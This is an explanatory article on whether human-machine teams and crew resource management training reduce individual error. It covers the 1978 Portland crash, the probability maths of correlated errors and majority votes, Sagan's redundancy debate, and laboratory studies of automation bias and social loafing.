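# Do Human-Machine Teams with Collective Decision Procedures Reduce Individual Error? The Evidence and the Limits of Teamwork Training

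## What team procedures and teamwork training are meant to do

Airlines, hospitals and armed forces guard against one person's mistake by basing important decisions on more than one judgement. For example, a second pilot watches the altitude, or a second nurse recalculates the dose. A rule that requires this is a collective decision procedure. When one of the judgements comes from an automated system, the people and the system form a human-machine team. These organisations also train their staff to work this way, mostly through crew resource management (CRM), which covers communication, leadership, workload sharing and mutual checking. Airlines developed CRM first, in large part because of a crash in 1978.

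### The Portland crash

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people on board, was approaching Portland, Oregon, when the crew lowered the landing gear and felt a thump and a sideways lurch. The cockpit lights did not confirm that the main gear had locked. The captain broke off the approach and circled at 5,000 feet to work on the problem.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) describes an aircraft that began to circle with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, enough for about an hour. An hour and three minutes later, it crashed in a wooded suburb about six miles from the airport, with all four engines stopped. Eight passengers, a flight attendant and the flight engineer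 died.

Nobody in the cockpit did that sum aloud. At about 17:49 the first officer asked what the fuel gauge showed, and the captain answered "Five", meaning 5,000 pounds. The captain then asked for a landing-weight card based on another fifteen minutes of flying, with three or four thousand pounds of fuel left at the end. "Not enough," the flight engineer said. "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." The captain still planned to land at about 18:05 with 4,000 pounds, although sixteen minutes of flying would have left nearer 1,500. Later he sent the flight engineer to check on the cabin preparations. When the flight engineer returned, he said they had "about three on the fuel", and the captain replied by telling him what to do with the fuel pumps after touchdown. The first officer later told the captain that they were losing an engine, and the captain asked why.

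The probable cause, according to the NTSB, was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and to respond to what his crew told him about it. A contributing factor was that the other two crew members either did not grasp how critical the fuel was or did not communicate their concern. The investigators faulted the first officer for comments that were neither positive nor direct until an engine had stopped. The flight engineer gave the plainest warning of the hour. Later accounts have simplified this a little. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, write that the investigators singled out a captain who did not accept his juniors' input and a flight engineer who was not assertive enough.

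The NTSB wrote that the junior crew members' input mattered because it provided redundancy, meaning a backup if the captain failed. It also pointed out that a captain who hears no objection from his first officer may conclude that his judgement is right, which reinforces any error he has made. On that reasoning, a checker who keeps quiet can be worse than no checker, because the captain believes he has a second opinion.

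United's operations manual told every crew member who noticed a departure from safe practice to advise the captain immediately. The crew also had the judgement of the company dispatcher on the ground, who agreed an 18:05 landing time with the captain and estimated that fuel would be low but sufficient. The NTSB found no fault with the dispatcher, but his estimate held only if the captain landed at that time, and his procedures gave him no further role in monitoring the fuel.

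### From accident reports to the 1979 workshop

The investigators thought they had seen this before, and in a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-79-47*, they listed five earlier airline accidents between 1972 and 1978 in which they said the "crew concept" had failed. Either the whole crew had fixed on one problem and stopped monitoring the flight, or a junior crew member's input had not reached the captain. The best known is Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1972 while its crew dealt with a faulty landing-gear light. The letter asked the FAA to urge airlines to teach captains "participative management" and to give everyone else in the cockpit assertiveness training.

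In *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet*, NASA psychologist Foushee cites a worldwide review of jet transport accidents from 1968 to 1976, in which more than 60 involved a breakdown in how the crew worked together. He also describes a 1979 study by H. P. Ruffell Smith that put Boeing 747 crews on a simulated flight from New York to London. The crews had to shut down an engine and deal with a hydraulic failure, bad weather and a cabin attendant who asked for help at the worst moments. Most of their trouble came from poor coordination, and little of it from lack of technical skill.

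Foushee describes a copilot's report to a confidential safety database. The copilot had watched his captain climb through an assigned altitude of 21,000 feet. He mentioned it too softly for the captain to hear, then said it again and pointed at the altimeter, and the captain went back down. The copilot wrote that this captain was approachable and that he had had no real reason to hold back. He thought many copilots shared his habit of double-checking everything before they spoke. The difference in rank or standing that makes juniors slow to challenge seniors is usually called the authority gradient. The copilot's report suggests that it can have this effect even when the senior person is approachable.

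NASA brought this research to a 1979 workshop with the airlines, *Resource Management on the Flightdeck*, where the training got its name, cockpit resource management, later changed to crew resource management (CRM). CRM did not come from the Portland crash alone. The NTSB letter mentions that NASA was already working with the industry and that several airlines had begun courses in command. KLM in the Netherlands had human factors training in the late 1970s. Sellards, in *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*, dates that airline's programme to 1979, two years before the United course that usually counts as the first comprehensive one in the United States. Portland provided a case in which the instrument panel showed every fact needed to save the aircraft and one crew member had already said most of them aloud.

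Two claims came out of this period, and people often confuse them. One is that a procedure requiring several judgements will catch one person's error, and the other is that training makes people use the procedure properly. Either could be true without the other. United's rule about advising the captain was sensible but did not save the flight. A well-drilled crew can also carry out a cross-check correctly and miss the error because both pilots are reading the same wrong number. So evidence that crews behave better after a course does not yet show that they make fewer mistakes, and a procedure that is sound in principle may do little in a cockpit where nobody likes to speak. Demand for the training has lasted. *Assert Yourself* (Werfelman, 2011) reported that the NTSB was again asking for assertiveness training for first officers, this time after a crash in 2009.

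### The main kinds of procedure

In a parallel check, two people or systems watch the same thing at the same time, as when a driver and a passenger both look for the motorway exit. It is fast, since whoever sees the exit first can call it. But an observer can rarely tell whether the second person is looking, and people may put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. At Portland the captain and the flight engineer could both see the fuel gauges, but apparently nobody had the specific job of watching them.

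A sequential check repeats the task after the first person has finished. For example, one pharmacist counts out the tablets and a colleague counts them again. If the colleague has already seen "28" on the slip, she may well count 28 even if that is wrong. A blinded check removes this influence by giving her the prescription and the tablets but not the first count, and the two compare figures only at the end. It takes more work because the second person has to do the whole task rather than glance over it.

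A vote or an average gives each person's judgement equal weight. For example, three friends might each write down how long a drive will take and plan on the mean of their guesses, or vote on whether to leave tonight or in the morning. Rank has little influence if everyone writes down an answer before anyone speaks, but two people who are wrong can still outvote one who is right. In an airline crew, by contrast, US regulations give the pilot in command final authority, so what the other crew members know can affect the decision only through that pilot.

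Speaking aloud is therefore important. In a challenge and response, one person calls out an item ("Back door?") and another has to look and answer ("Locked"). Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, describe a fuller form that airlines teach as "verbalize, verify, monitor". A pilot taxiing at an unfamiliar airport says "I intend to turn right" well before the turn. The other pilot compares this with the cleared route and confirms it, and both then watch the aircraft make the turn. The first pilot can also ask a question ("Is the next turn to the right?"). The words must come before the action, while there is still time to object, and the exchange is incomplete until somebody replies. Under this rule, a remark about fuel that the captain doesn't answer would be an unfinished check.

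Two-person authorisation is stricter. For example, a company's bank releases a large payment only when two directors have signed for it, so either can block it. The rule protects against fraud and haste as much as against honest error. However, one mistaken refusal blocks a correct action, and the rule only helps when the danger comes from taking an action. It would not have helped the Portland crew, who ran out of fuel by carrying on as they were, because there was no new action for a second person to refuse.

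### When one member is a machine

A machine can fill any of three roles in these procedures. It may advise, as a navigation app does when it proposes a route. It may check a person's work, as a lane-departure alarm checks the driver. Or a person may check its output, as an editor does when comparing a machine translation with the original. Shively and colleagues at NASA note that newer systems can suggest courses of action and can monitor the surroundings and the operator's actions and physiology. They argue that pilots should treat such systems as teammates and that CRM should expand to cover them.

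Automation is only partly comparable to a human colleague. An alarm sounds regardless of any authority gradient in the crew, though a captain can disregard it as easily as he can a flight engineer. Automation also fails differently. Shively and colleagues call it brittle because it performs well in the conditions its designers anticipated but can break down badly outside them. A person who has seen it succeed many times has had little practice at noticing when it fails.

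Researchers call it automation bias when people use an automated cue instead of searching for information and checking it themselves. It leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing an event because the automation did not signal it, as when a driver reverses into a low post because the parking sensor did not sound. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction without checking it or despite other evidence, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a road-closed sign. Either error counts as over-reliance when it involves accepting wrong machine advice. Under-reliance is the opposite error of rejecting correct machine advice, and a warning to distrust the machine could easily make it more common.

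Automation bias can leave a procedure collective in name only, with one judgement instead of two, as when an editor approves a machine's translation without looking at the original. A milder version of this problem is more common and harder to spot. Two judges may both work honestly and still have correlated errors, meaning that they go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce, perhaps because they used the same map or sensor. Replacing a second pilot with a computer may reduce or increase this overlap, depending on where the computer gets its data.

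### How the training developed

Helmreich and colleagues divide the first two decades of CRM, which began in 1979, into five generations. United's 1981 course was based on a management seminar called the Managerial Grid. Pilots assessed their own leadership style and, in many early programmes, played games such as ranking survival supplies for a party lost on the Moon. Some pilots called it "charm school". From the mid-1980s, courses focused on the crew as a group and on topics more closely related to flying, such as briefings, stress and situational awareness. In the early 1990s, airlines added modules on automation and included cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics. Under a voluntary FAA scheme that began in 1990, they also built CRM into technical training and simulator sessions and added some of its behaviours to checklists. Helmreich and colleagues worried that crews had lost sight of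 CRM's purpose. When asked what CRM was, crews typically said that it helped them work together better, and their acceptance of its ideas tended to decline in the years after the first course. The fifth generation, which Helmreich and colleagues proposed in response, assumes that error is inevitable and gives CRM three aims: to avoid errors, to catch those that begin before they take effect, and to mitigate the consequences of the rest. A sixth generation, threat and error management, dates from the early 2000s and also has crews anticipate threats, from bad weather to an inexperienced colleague. In *Whither CRM?*, Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026) doubt that the generations were so distinct and describe a slow, piecemeal evolution instead.

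Pilots now practise fairly concrete behaviours in CRM. Shively and colleagues list briefings before and during the flight, repeating a message back to the sender, watching a colleague's workload and taking over tasks when it gets too high, and giving and taking correction without offence. A pilot who has important information is supposed to keep trying other ways of passing it on until it has clearly been received. The captain remains in charge. Shively and colleagues suggest treating these practices as standard operating procedures for the human team, alongside those that crews already had for the aircraft.

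Helmreich and colleagues illustrate the three aims with an error that involves a machine. A pilot types the wrong waypoint into the flight management computer, and the aircraft will fly into a hillside if it follows the instruction. A careful briefing on the approach, together with a habit of reading entries aloud and verifying them, would probably have prevented the error. If it happens anyway, the other pilot can catch it by cross-checking the entry before anyone executes it. If the computer is already steering towards the wrong point, a crew that keeps monitoring its position and asks why the aircraft is turning still has time to climb away.

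## When a second judgement reduces error, according to probability theory

If two checkers work independently, the probability that both miss an error is the product of their individual miss rates. Suppose an inspector misses 30% of the faulty parts on a production line. A second inspector who is equally good and works independently will miss 30% of the parts the first one missed, so together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. A third such inspector reduces this to 2.7%. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the same calculation as detection rates, which rise from 70% to 91% and then to 97.3%.

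Here, "independently" means that knowing the first inspector missed a part tells you nothing about whether the second will miss it too. Cymek points out that people who repeat each other's work are rarely independent, because they usually know that somebody else is doing the same task, and this can change how they behave. They may also find the same faults hard to see.

### Correlated errors

If two checkers each miss a share p of the faults, and their misses have a correlation of r, then the chance that both miss the same fault is

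p² + r·p(1 − p)

The correlation is 0 when the checkers are independent and 1 when they miss exactly the same faults. With p = 30% and r = 0.3, the formula gives 9% plus 6.3%, so both checkers miss 15.3% of faults. The second checker is useful only for faults the first one missed, and she misses 51% of those, compared with 30% of all faults.

Correlation between checkers' errors removes more of the benefit of a second check when the checkers are good. Two nurses who each miss 1% of dosing errors would both miss one in 10,000 if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both miss about 31 in 10,000. The second nurse then reduces missed errors by a factor of about three, compared with 100 under independence.

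Errors can correlate even if the checkers never meet. Suppose half the faults are deep scratches, which each inspector misses 10% of the time, and half are hairline cracks, which each misses 50% of the time. Each inspector misses 30% of faults overall. If their errors are independent within each type of fault, both miss 1% of the scratches and 25% of the cracks. That averages 13%, compared with the 9% expected if their errors were independent overall. This happens whenever some faults are harder than others for everyone. A checker who works differently, perhaps with another instrument, may find different faults hard, which is why engineers value *diversity*. *On Diversity, and the Elusiveness of Independence* compares it to asking somebody else to look over our work because we expect a different outlook to reveal problems we have missed.

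### How often people and machines are wrong together

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, preprint, October 2026) measured this overlap in three existing collections of human judgements. In the first, 2,571 people labelled 10,000 images. In the second, 2,442 people judged which emotion an actor was portraying in 7,442 clips. The third came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and covered 6,608 forecasters and 497 questions whose answers were known by then. For the images, three people who judged the same item were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For both the clips and the forecasts, they were all wrong 2.7 times as often.

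These ratios use imaginary independent judges of the same accuracy as the baseline, so they do not remove the effect of hard items. In the example of scratches and cracks, three inspectors who never influence each other would all miss the same 6.3% of faults, while independence predicts 2.7%, so the ratio is already 2.3. A ratio of 2.7 could therefore come from difficulty alone. The ratio of 39 is also less dramatic than it looks, because the ratio rises when errors are rare. If a tenth of the images were so blurred that everyone had an even chance of mislabelling them, and nobody mislabelled the rest, people would mislabel 5% of images and the ratio would be 100. Beaumaster and Schrater class their human analyses as exploratory, meaning that they chose them after seeing the data.

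An organisation can work out how many faults will get past its checkers without knowing what causes the overlap, but it needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. A blinded check should help if the checkers influence each other. If the fault itself is hard to see, blinding won't help much, and the checkers need better evidence.

Beaumaster and Schrater adjusted for difficulty in the forecasting data by fitting a model of how hard each question was and how accurate each forecaster was. They then looked for people who were wrong together more often than the model predicted. Teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters from different teams, and for groups of three the figure was 1.21. Forecasters who had only received the same training showed no excess. The tournament assigned the training at random but may not have assigned the teams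 at random, so like-minded people could have ended up together. Even if teamwork caused all of the excess among teammates, that excess is small compared with the factor of 2.7, so hard questions probably account for most of the overlap in errors.

Choosing more accurate people reduces shared errors less than it would if their errors were independent. Three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected under independence. Across the three datasets, as accuracy rose, the rate at which all three people were wrong fell roughly in proportion to one person's error rate. Under independence, it would have fallen in proportion to the cube of that error rate.

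The errors of copies of the same AI model overlapped even more. Beaumaster and Schrater had language models read the opening rounds of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and work out which of two conventions each player used for giving hints. On players for whom there was some evidence, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and three copies of it were all wrong 16% of the time. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time, but three copies were all wrong 9% of the time. Beaumaster and Schrater convert each team into the number of independent observers, of the same accuracy, who would all be wrong equally often. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 such observers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 to 1.11. Teams drawn from four different Claude models were all wrong 7.5% of the time, a little less often than the Opus copies, although the models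 in them were less accurate on average. These results come from one card game and one family of prompts, but they suggest that asking the same AI again is a poor way to check its answer.

### Lost effort

Checkers can also let a pair down by trying less hard. Suppose one person working alone detects a share d of the faults. A pair does better than that person only if each member still detects more than

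1 − √(1 − d)

For d = 70% this comes to about 45%. Each inspector could lose more than a third of her usual detection rate before the pair did worse than one inspector working properly. This margin is smaller for better inspectors: at d = 90% each member must still detect 68%, and at d = 99% each must detect 90%. Correlated errors also reduce the margin. If the inspectors' errors in the first example have a correlation of 0.3, the break-even point rises from 45% to about 53%.

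In experiments, researchers have measured whether people slacken this much when they monitor automation in pairs. Cymek notes that people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they do it with others, but that they may also try harder when others can see what each person contributed, or when they think their partner is weak.

### Majority votes and Condorcet's jury theorem

In the inspection examples, one person's detection is enough, but in a majority vote more than half the group must be right. The classic result about such votes is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has one right and one wrong answer, and that each voter has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. If that chance is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty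 as the group grows.

If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in another 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. By the same theorem, majority voting increases error when each judge is wrong more often than right. On cases where each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further.

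Good judges can be more likely to be wrong than right on particular cases, and a majority vote then makes error more likely. If three doctors read a scan on which an AI system has outlined the wrong area, and each has a 60% chance of accepting the outline, the majority will accept it 64.8% of the time. This can happen even if the doctors don't confer or defer to each other, because the same outline misleads them all and the vote strengthens its influence. A faulty instrument display can mislead a crew in the same way.

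A good average can conceal such cases. Suppose that the doctors are each right 80% of the time on three quarters of the scans and 40% of the time on the remaining quarter, where the AI is misleading. Each doctor's average is still 70%. Majority voting raises overall accuracy to 76%, because accuracy on the ordinary scans rises to 89.6%, but accuracy on the misleading scans falls to 35.2%. A very large panel would get nearly all the ordinary scans right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its overall accuracy would approach 75% rather than 100%.

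Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain why the theorem does not apply here. Condorcet's version of independence requires that, once the truth is fixed, one juror's vote gives no further information about another's. Jurors in a courtroom, like the members of many expert panels, break this condition because they share a body of evidence that can mislead them all. If a fuel gauge is wrong on 2% of flights and the crew have nothing else to go by, a crew of twenty will be misled on as many flights as a crew of two. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a general tension between the theorem's assumptions that votes are independent and that each voter is usually right. The scans illustrate this tension. Each doctor is usually right across all the scans, but the doctors' errors correlate. The errors are independent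 among scans of the same type, but the doctors are not usually right on the misleading ones.

Researchers have tested using an AI system to break ties between two doctors. The system will help more if it makes mistakes on different scans from the doctors.

### The price in false alarms

A checker can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. The rule for combining judgements determines which kind of error becomes more common. The table assumes three independent inspectors who each miss 30% of faulty parts and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones.

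| Rule for rejecting a part | Faulty parts missed | Sound parts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector decides alone | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three can reject | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must agree | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 65.7% | 0.01% |

The rule under which anyone can raise the alarm achieves the impressive 2.7% figure, but it nearly triples the false alarms. Only the majority rule improves on a single inspector in both columns of the table, though it improves detection much less than the first rule does. Requiring everyone to agree is a very bad way to find faults, but it suits two-person authorisation, where the aim is to prevent wrong actions.

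False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. Cymek gives a rate of three to five cancers per 1,000 breast screenings. If we apply the same invented error rates to 1,000 women, four of whom have cancer, one reader finds 2.8 cancers on average and recalls about 50 healthy women. Two independent readers, either of whom can recall a woman, find 3.6 cancers and recall about 97 healthy women. The second reader adds less than one cancer found and about 47 false alarms, a trade that may well be worth making. Of the studies of actual double reading that Cymek reviews, some found a small gain in cancers detected, some found no difference, and one reported that false alarms outweighed the gain.

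Correlated errors make failure more likely when one person is supposed to be the other's backup, but less likely when a job needs both of them to be right. Beaumaster and Schrater illustrate this with two judgements that are each right 80% of the time. If the task fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time when the two always err together. If it fails when either is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time when they always err together.

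### Sagan's argument that redundancy can lower safety

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued that adding people or parts can make a whole system less safe. He wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) after the attacks of September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. He warned that adding guards could backfire in three ways.

An added part can destroy the others, which engineers call a *common-mode error*. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints an example from Sagan, which assumes for illustration that 40% of a jet's engine failures also disable all the other engines, for example through a fire. Suppose also that each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight (far too high for a real one) and that the aircraft can fly on a single engine. With one engine, it crashes on 1%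 of flights. A second engine lowers this to 0.8%, but a third raises it to 1.2%, because it adds almost nothing as a backup and is another engine that can catch fire. According to Sagan, Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it gave the 777 two engines. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because each new guard could be an insider who helps the attackers.

People may also do less because they know they have a backup. Sagan calls this *social shirking*, and it accounts for the lost effort in the earlier calculation. He says engineers tend to overlook it because the spare parts in a machine are unaware of each other. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, offers NASA's Genesis spacecraft as a possible example. It crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, after more than 100 people had helped review it. Norman suspects that the number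 of reviewers was part of the reason nobody noticed, though they may have missed the fault just because it was hard to see.

Finally, a backup may encourage people to take greater risks, which Sagan calls *overcompensation*. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The joint that failed was sealed by two rubber O-rings, the second in case hot gas got past the first. On the night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that cold weather would make the first ring slow to seal. Four senior Thiokol managers had supported a delay but, according to Sagan, changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. However, the cold stiffened both rings. Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch on time, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes it to rules that had gradually made the risk seem acceptable.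 These explanations are compatible, since the reminder about the second ring could have swayed people who were already under pressure.

Norman adds that when safeguards get in the way of work, the most dedicated staff will be tempted to bypass them, for example by propping open a locked door. A second nurse who saves time by signing for a dose without recalculating it would similarly be bypassing a safeguard.

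### Replies to Sagan

Sagan's critics mostly accepted that these things can happen but disputed how much they matter. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined the numbers in the shirking argument. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards. Assuming the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, two guards are 84% effective together and five are only 56% effective.

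Bunn changed one assumption, letting each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, so that it shrinks without reaching zero. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. If the loss is 5% per guard, the force becomes and stays almost perfectly effective for any realistic number of guards. Bunn thought his version more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that a sixth guard makes the rest useless. But there were no public data on the size of the effect, and he said the true shape of the curve was unknown.

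He also listed ways that more guards can help. Guards who think that attackers would outgun them may run away, and a larger force may give them a reason to stay. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among twenty probably isn't. A larger force can also have enough people for a two-person rule on its most sensitive tasks, which protects against the insider that Sagan feared. He added that hurried expansion can mean longer shifts, weaker background checks and shorter training, but an organisation could avoid these problems by adding people more slowly.

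In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) thought the concept of redundancy had little relevance to guards. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, reports the objection that a guard cannot necessarily do the whole job alone, whereas a spare engine can. This distinction matters for other teams too. A second pilot can fly the aircraft and so is a full backup, but a flight engineer who watches the fuel has a different job from the captain.

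Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, complained that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and distinguished two kinds of related failure. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when an exploding engine destroys its neighbour. In the other kind, an outside cause affects both parts, as the cold did to the O-rings. The same distinction applies to people. A captain who talks his first officer into a mistake has started a cascade, which a blinded check could prevent. If two pilots err because they read the same faulty instrument, their errors have a common outside cause, and they need a second instrument.

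Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of a site that hires more guards whenever security seems too low. Insider threats made the policy backfire: security rose at first and then fell, and the managers responded by hiring more guards, whom they were even less able to supervise. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself but left the site more vulnerable to an insider. The simulation took its mechanisms from Sagan's article, so it can show that his argument is consistent but not that real guards behave this way. It also held the capacity to supervise guards constant while their number grew, which accounts for much of the result.

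Bunn suggested gathering evidence about real guards from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage with weapons similar to those used in laser tag. Analysts could compare how guard forces of different sizes perform. However, the guards know when a test is taking place, and Bunn recognised that they are least likely to leave the work to someone else during a test.

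## Laboratory experiments on pairs who monitor and check automation

Sagan and his critics argued, with little data, about how much people slacken when they have a backup. Psychologists have measured this in the laboratory. They typically sit students in front of a simulated cockpit or control room, give them an automated system that is nearly always right, and record how often the students check it or catch its mistakes. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran the early experiments with NASA in the 1990s. Dietlind Cymek, Dietrich Manzey and their colleagues in Berlin have run most of the later ones.

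### One person with an automated aid

To judge a pair, we need to know how one person performs with the same automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short "flights" on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't react.

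Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave instructions that conflicted with the instruments on another six, so each student had six chances to make an omission error and six to make a commission error.

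The aid helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

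Skitka reports 65% accuracy on the unannounced events with the aid and 97% without, but her mean of 2.44 misses out of six with the aid gives an accuracy of 59%. The mean is probably correct because it fits the other scores. The students with the aid got 83.03 of the 88 ordinary events right, and adding 3.56 unannounced events and 2.08 misleading ones gives exactly 88.67.

The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always obeyed it would have scored 88. The human-machine team scored higher than a person working alone, but less than one point higher than the aid. If the students had watched their instruments as well as the unaided group did whenever the aid was silent or wrong, the team would have scored about 95.

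The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these results. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds. They don't seem to have put the saved effort into flying, since their tracking was no better than the other group's, and both groups rated the task equally difficult.

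People still make commission errors at about this rate. In the 2025 experiment *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's recommended manoeuvre on 75.3% of trials when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong. A version of the aid designed to be more transparent did not significantly change how often they followed wrong advice. Some researchers worry that fluent AI-written advice will make automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no studies that had tested this directly.

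### Adding a second crew member

Skitka found reasons in earlier research to expect that two people watching the same instruments would miss less than one, and reasons to expect that they would not. People often do simple, well-practised tasks better when others are present. The psychologist Zajonc explained this by proposing that company strengthens whatever response a person is already most inclined to make, which helps on easy tasks and hurts on unfamiliar ones. But Skitka also cites a 1989 study of social loafing in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an everyday object as they did alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes, a task close to a pilot's monitoring of gauges.

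Her crew experiment used the same simulation with 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, Skitka randomly chose one student as the pilot, who handled the joystick and all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through up to 75 multiplication problems, a stand-in for navigation and radio work. She told both students that they were responsible for monitoring. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

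Skitka tested two remedies at the same time. She told a third of the crews and solo operators that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and another third that they *must*. The remaining third also had to check, but she first warned them that people over-rely on automated aids and explained what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions.

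On average, participants made 1.85 of six possible omission errors (missing what the aid missed) and 3.25 of six possible commission errors (following the aid when it was wrong). Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either. In a 2000 journal article, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that teams and solo operators were equally likely to make each kind of error.

Teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors by about a third. Those who had this instruction made 2.59, compared with 3.84 among those who were told only that they could check. Those ordered to check made 3.31, which was not significantly fewer, and the "Verify" prompt made no significant difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors. One possible reason is that a wrong instruction can prompt a trained person to check it, whereas nothing on the screen prompts a check when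 the aid is silent. To catch an omission, the crew has to keep scanning the instruments.

Even the best-instructed group followed wrong advice 43% of the time. The analysis also covered only omission and commission errors, so we don't know whether the instruction made people reject more correct advice. If it did, some of the improvement came with under-reliance on the automation.

### How much the crew experiment proves

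A result of "no significant difference" could mean that the second person is useless or that the experiment was too small to show a benefit. Skitka's report gives one average for everybody rather than separate averages for pairs and solo operators, so it does not show how large the difference was. If a person alone misses 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and two people miss events independently, a pair would miss only about 0.57. With 48 crews, 48 solo operators and the variation that Skitka reports, the experiment would have had a better than nine in ten chance of detecting a gain that large. It would probably have failed to detect a gain of half an event. The result is therefore good evidence against the full benefit that independence predicts, but weak evidence against a modest one.

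Each combination of instruction and prompt had only eight crews and eight solo operators, which is too few to tell whether, for example, learning about automation bias helps a pair more than it helps one person.

The co-pilot was also doing multiplication, so could monitor the gauges only part of the time at best. A co-pilot who did notice a gauge in the red zone had to tell the pilot, who then had to press the right button before the gauge reset. This is fairly realistic, since real co-pilots have other work too, but it means that the pairs could have done poorly even if both members tried hard. The instructions that Skitka describes also include nothing like the challenge and response that airlines use. Both students had to watch the gauges, but neither had to call out a reading or wait for an answer.

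The students were not pilots, so their results may not hold for professional crews. Researchers at NASA's Ames centre ran a companion experiment with professional pilots in a flight simulator. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in those crews, but that the experiment used only two-person crews and had no solo pilots for comparison. This distinction is missing from later papers. Cymek, for example, cites both the student and pilot experiments as comparisons of teams with individuals that found no team advantage. The pilot experiment shows that professional crews make these errors, but to tell whether lone pilots would have made more, we would need figures from other experiments, which used different tasks and pilots.

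Skitka's crew experiment also counted errors without measuring how much each person checked. The pairs may have loafed, they may have been too busy or too slow to communicate, or both members may have missed the same events. The Berlin researchers designed their experiments to separate loafing from the other possible causes.

### Social loafing in a simulated chemical plant

According to a widely used theory of social loafing, people put in effort only to the extent that they expect it to help bring about something they value. They therefore try less when nobody can tell who did what, when their partner is good at the job, or when their own work duplicates their partner's. Many double checks fit this description, since a second look at a display that a reliable colleague is already watching usually changes nothing.

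Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), gave 36 participants, nearly all of them students, three jobs in a simulated chemical plant. The participants ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, and changed the coolant in two vessels by opening and closing valves. They also monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and another soon followed. The computer recorded every click, so the researchers could count how often each person checked.

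Some participants did all three jobs alone. The others did the first two jobs alone but shared the monitoring with a partner behind a partition. The partners could not talk, and neither would learn what the other had found. The researchers told them that only the pair's combined result would count.

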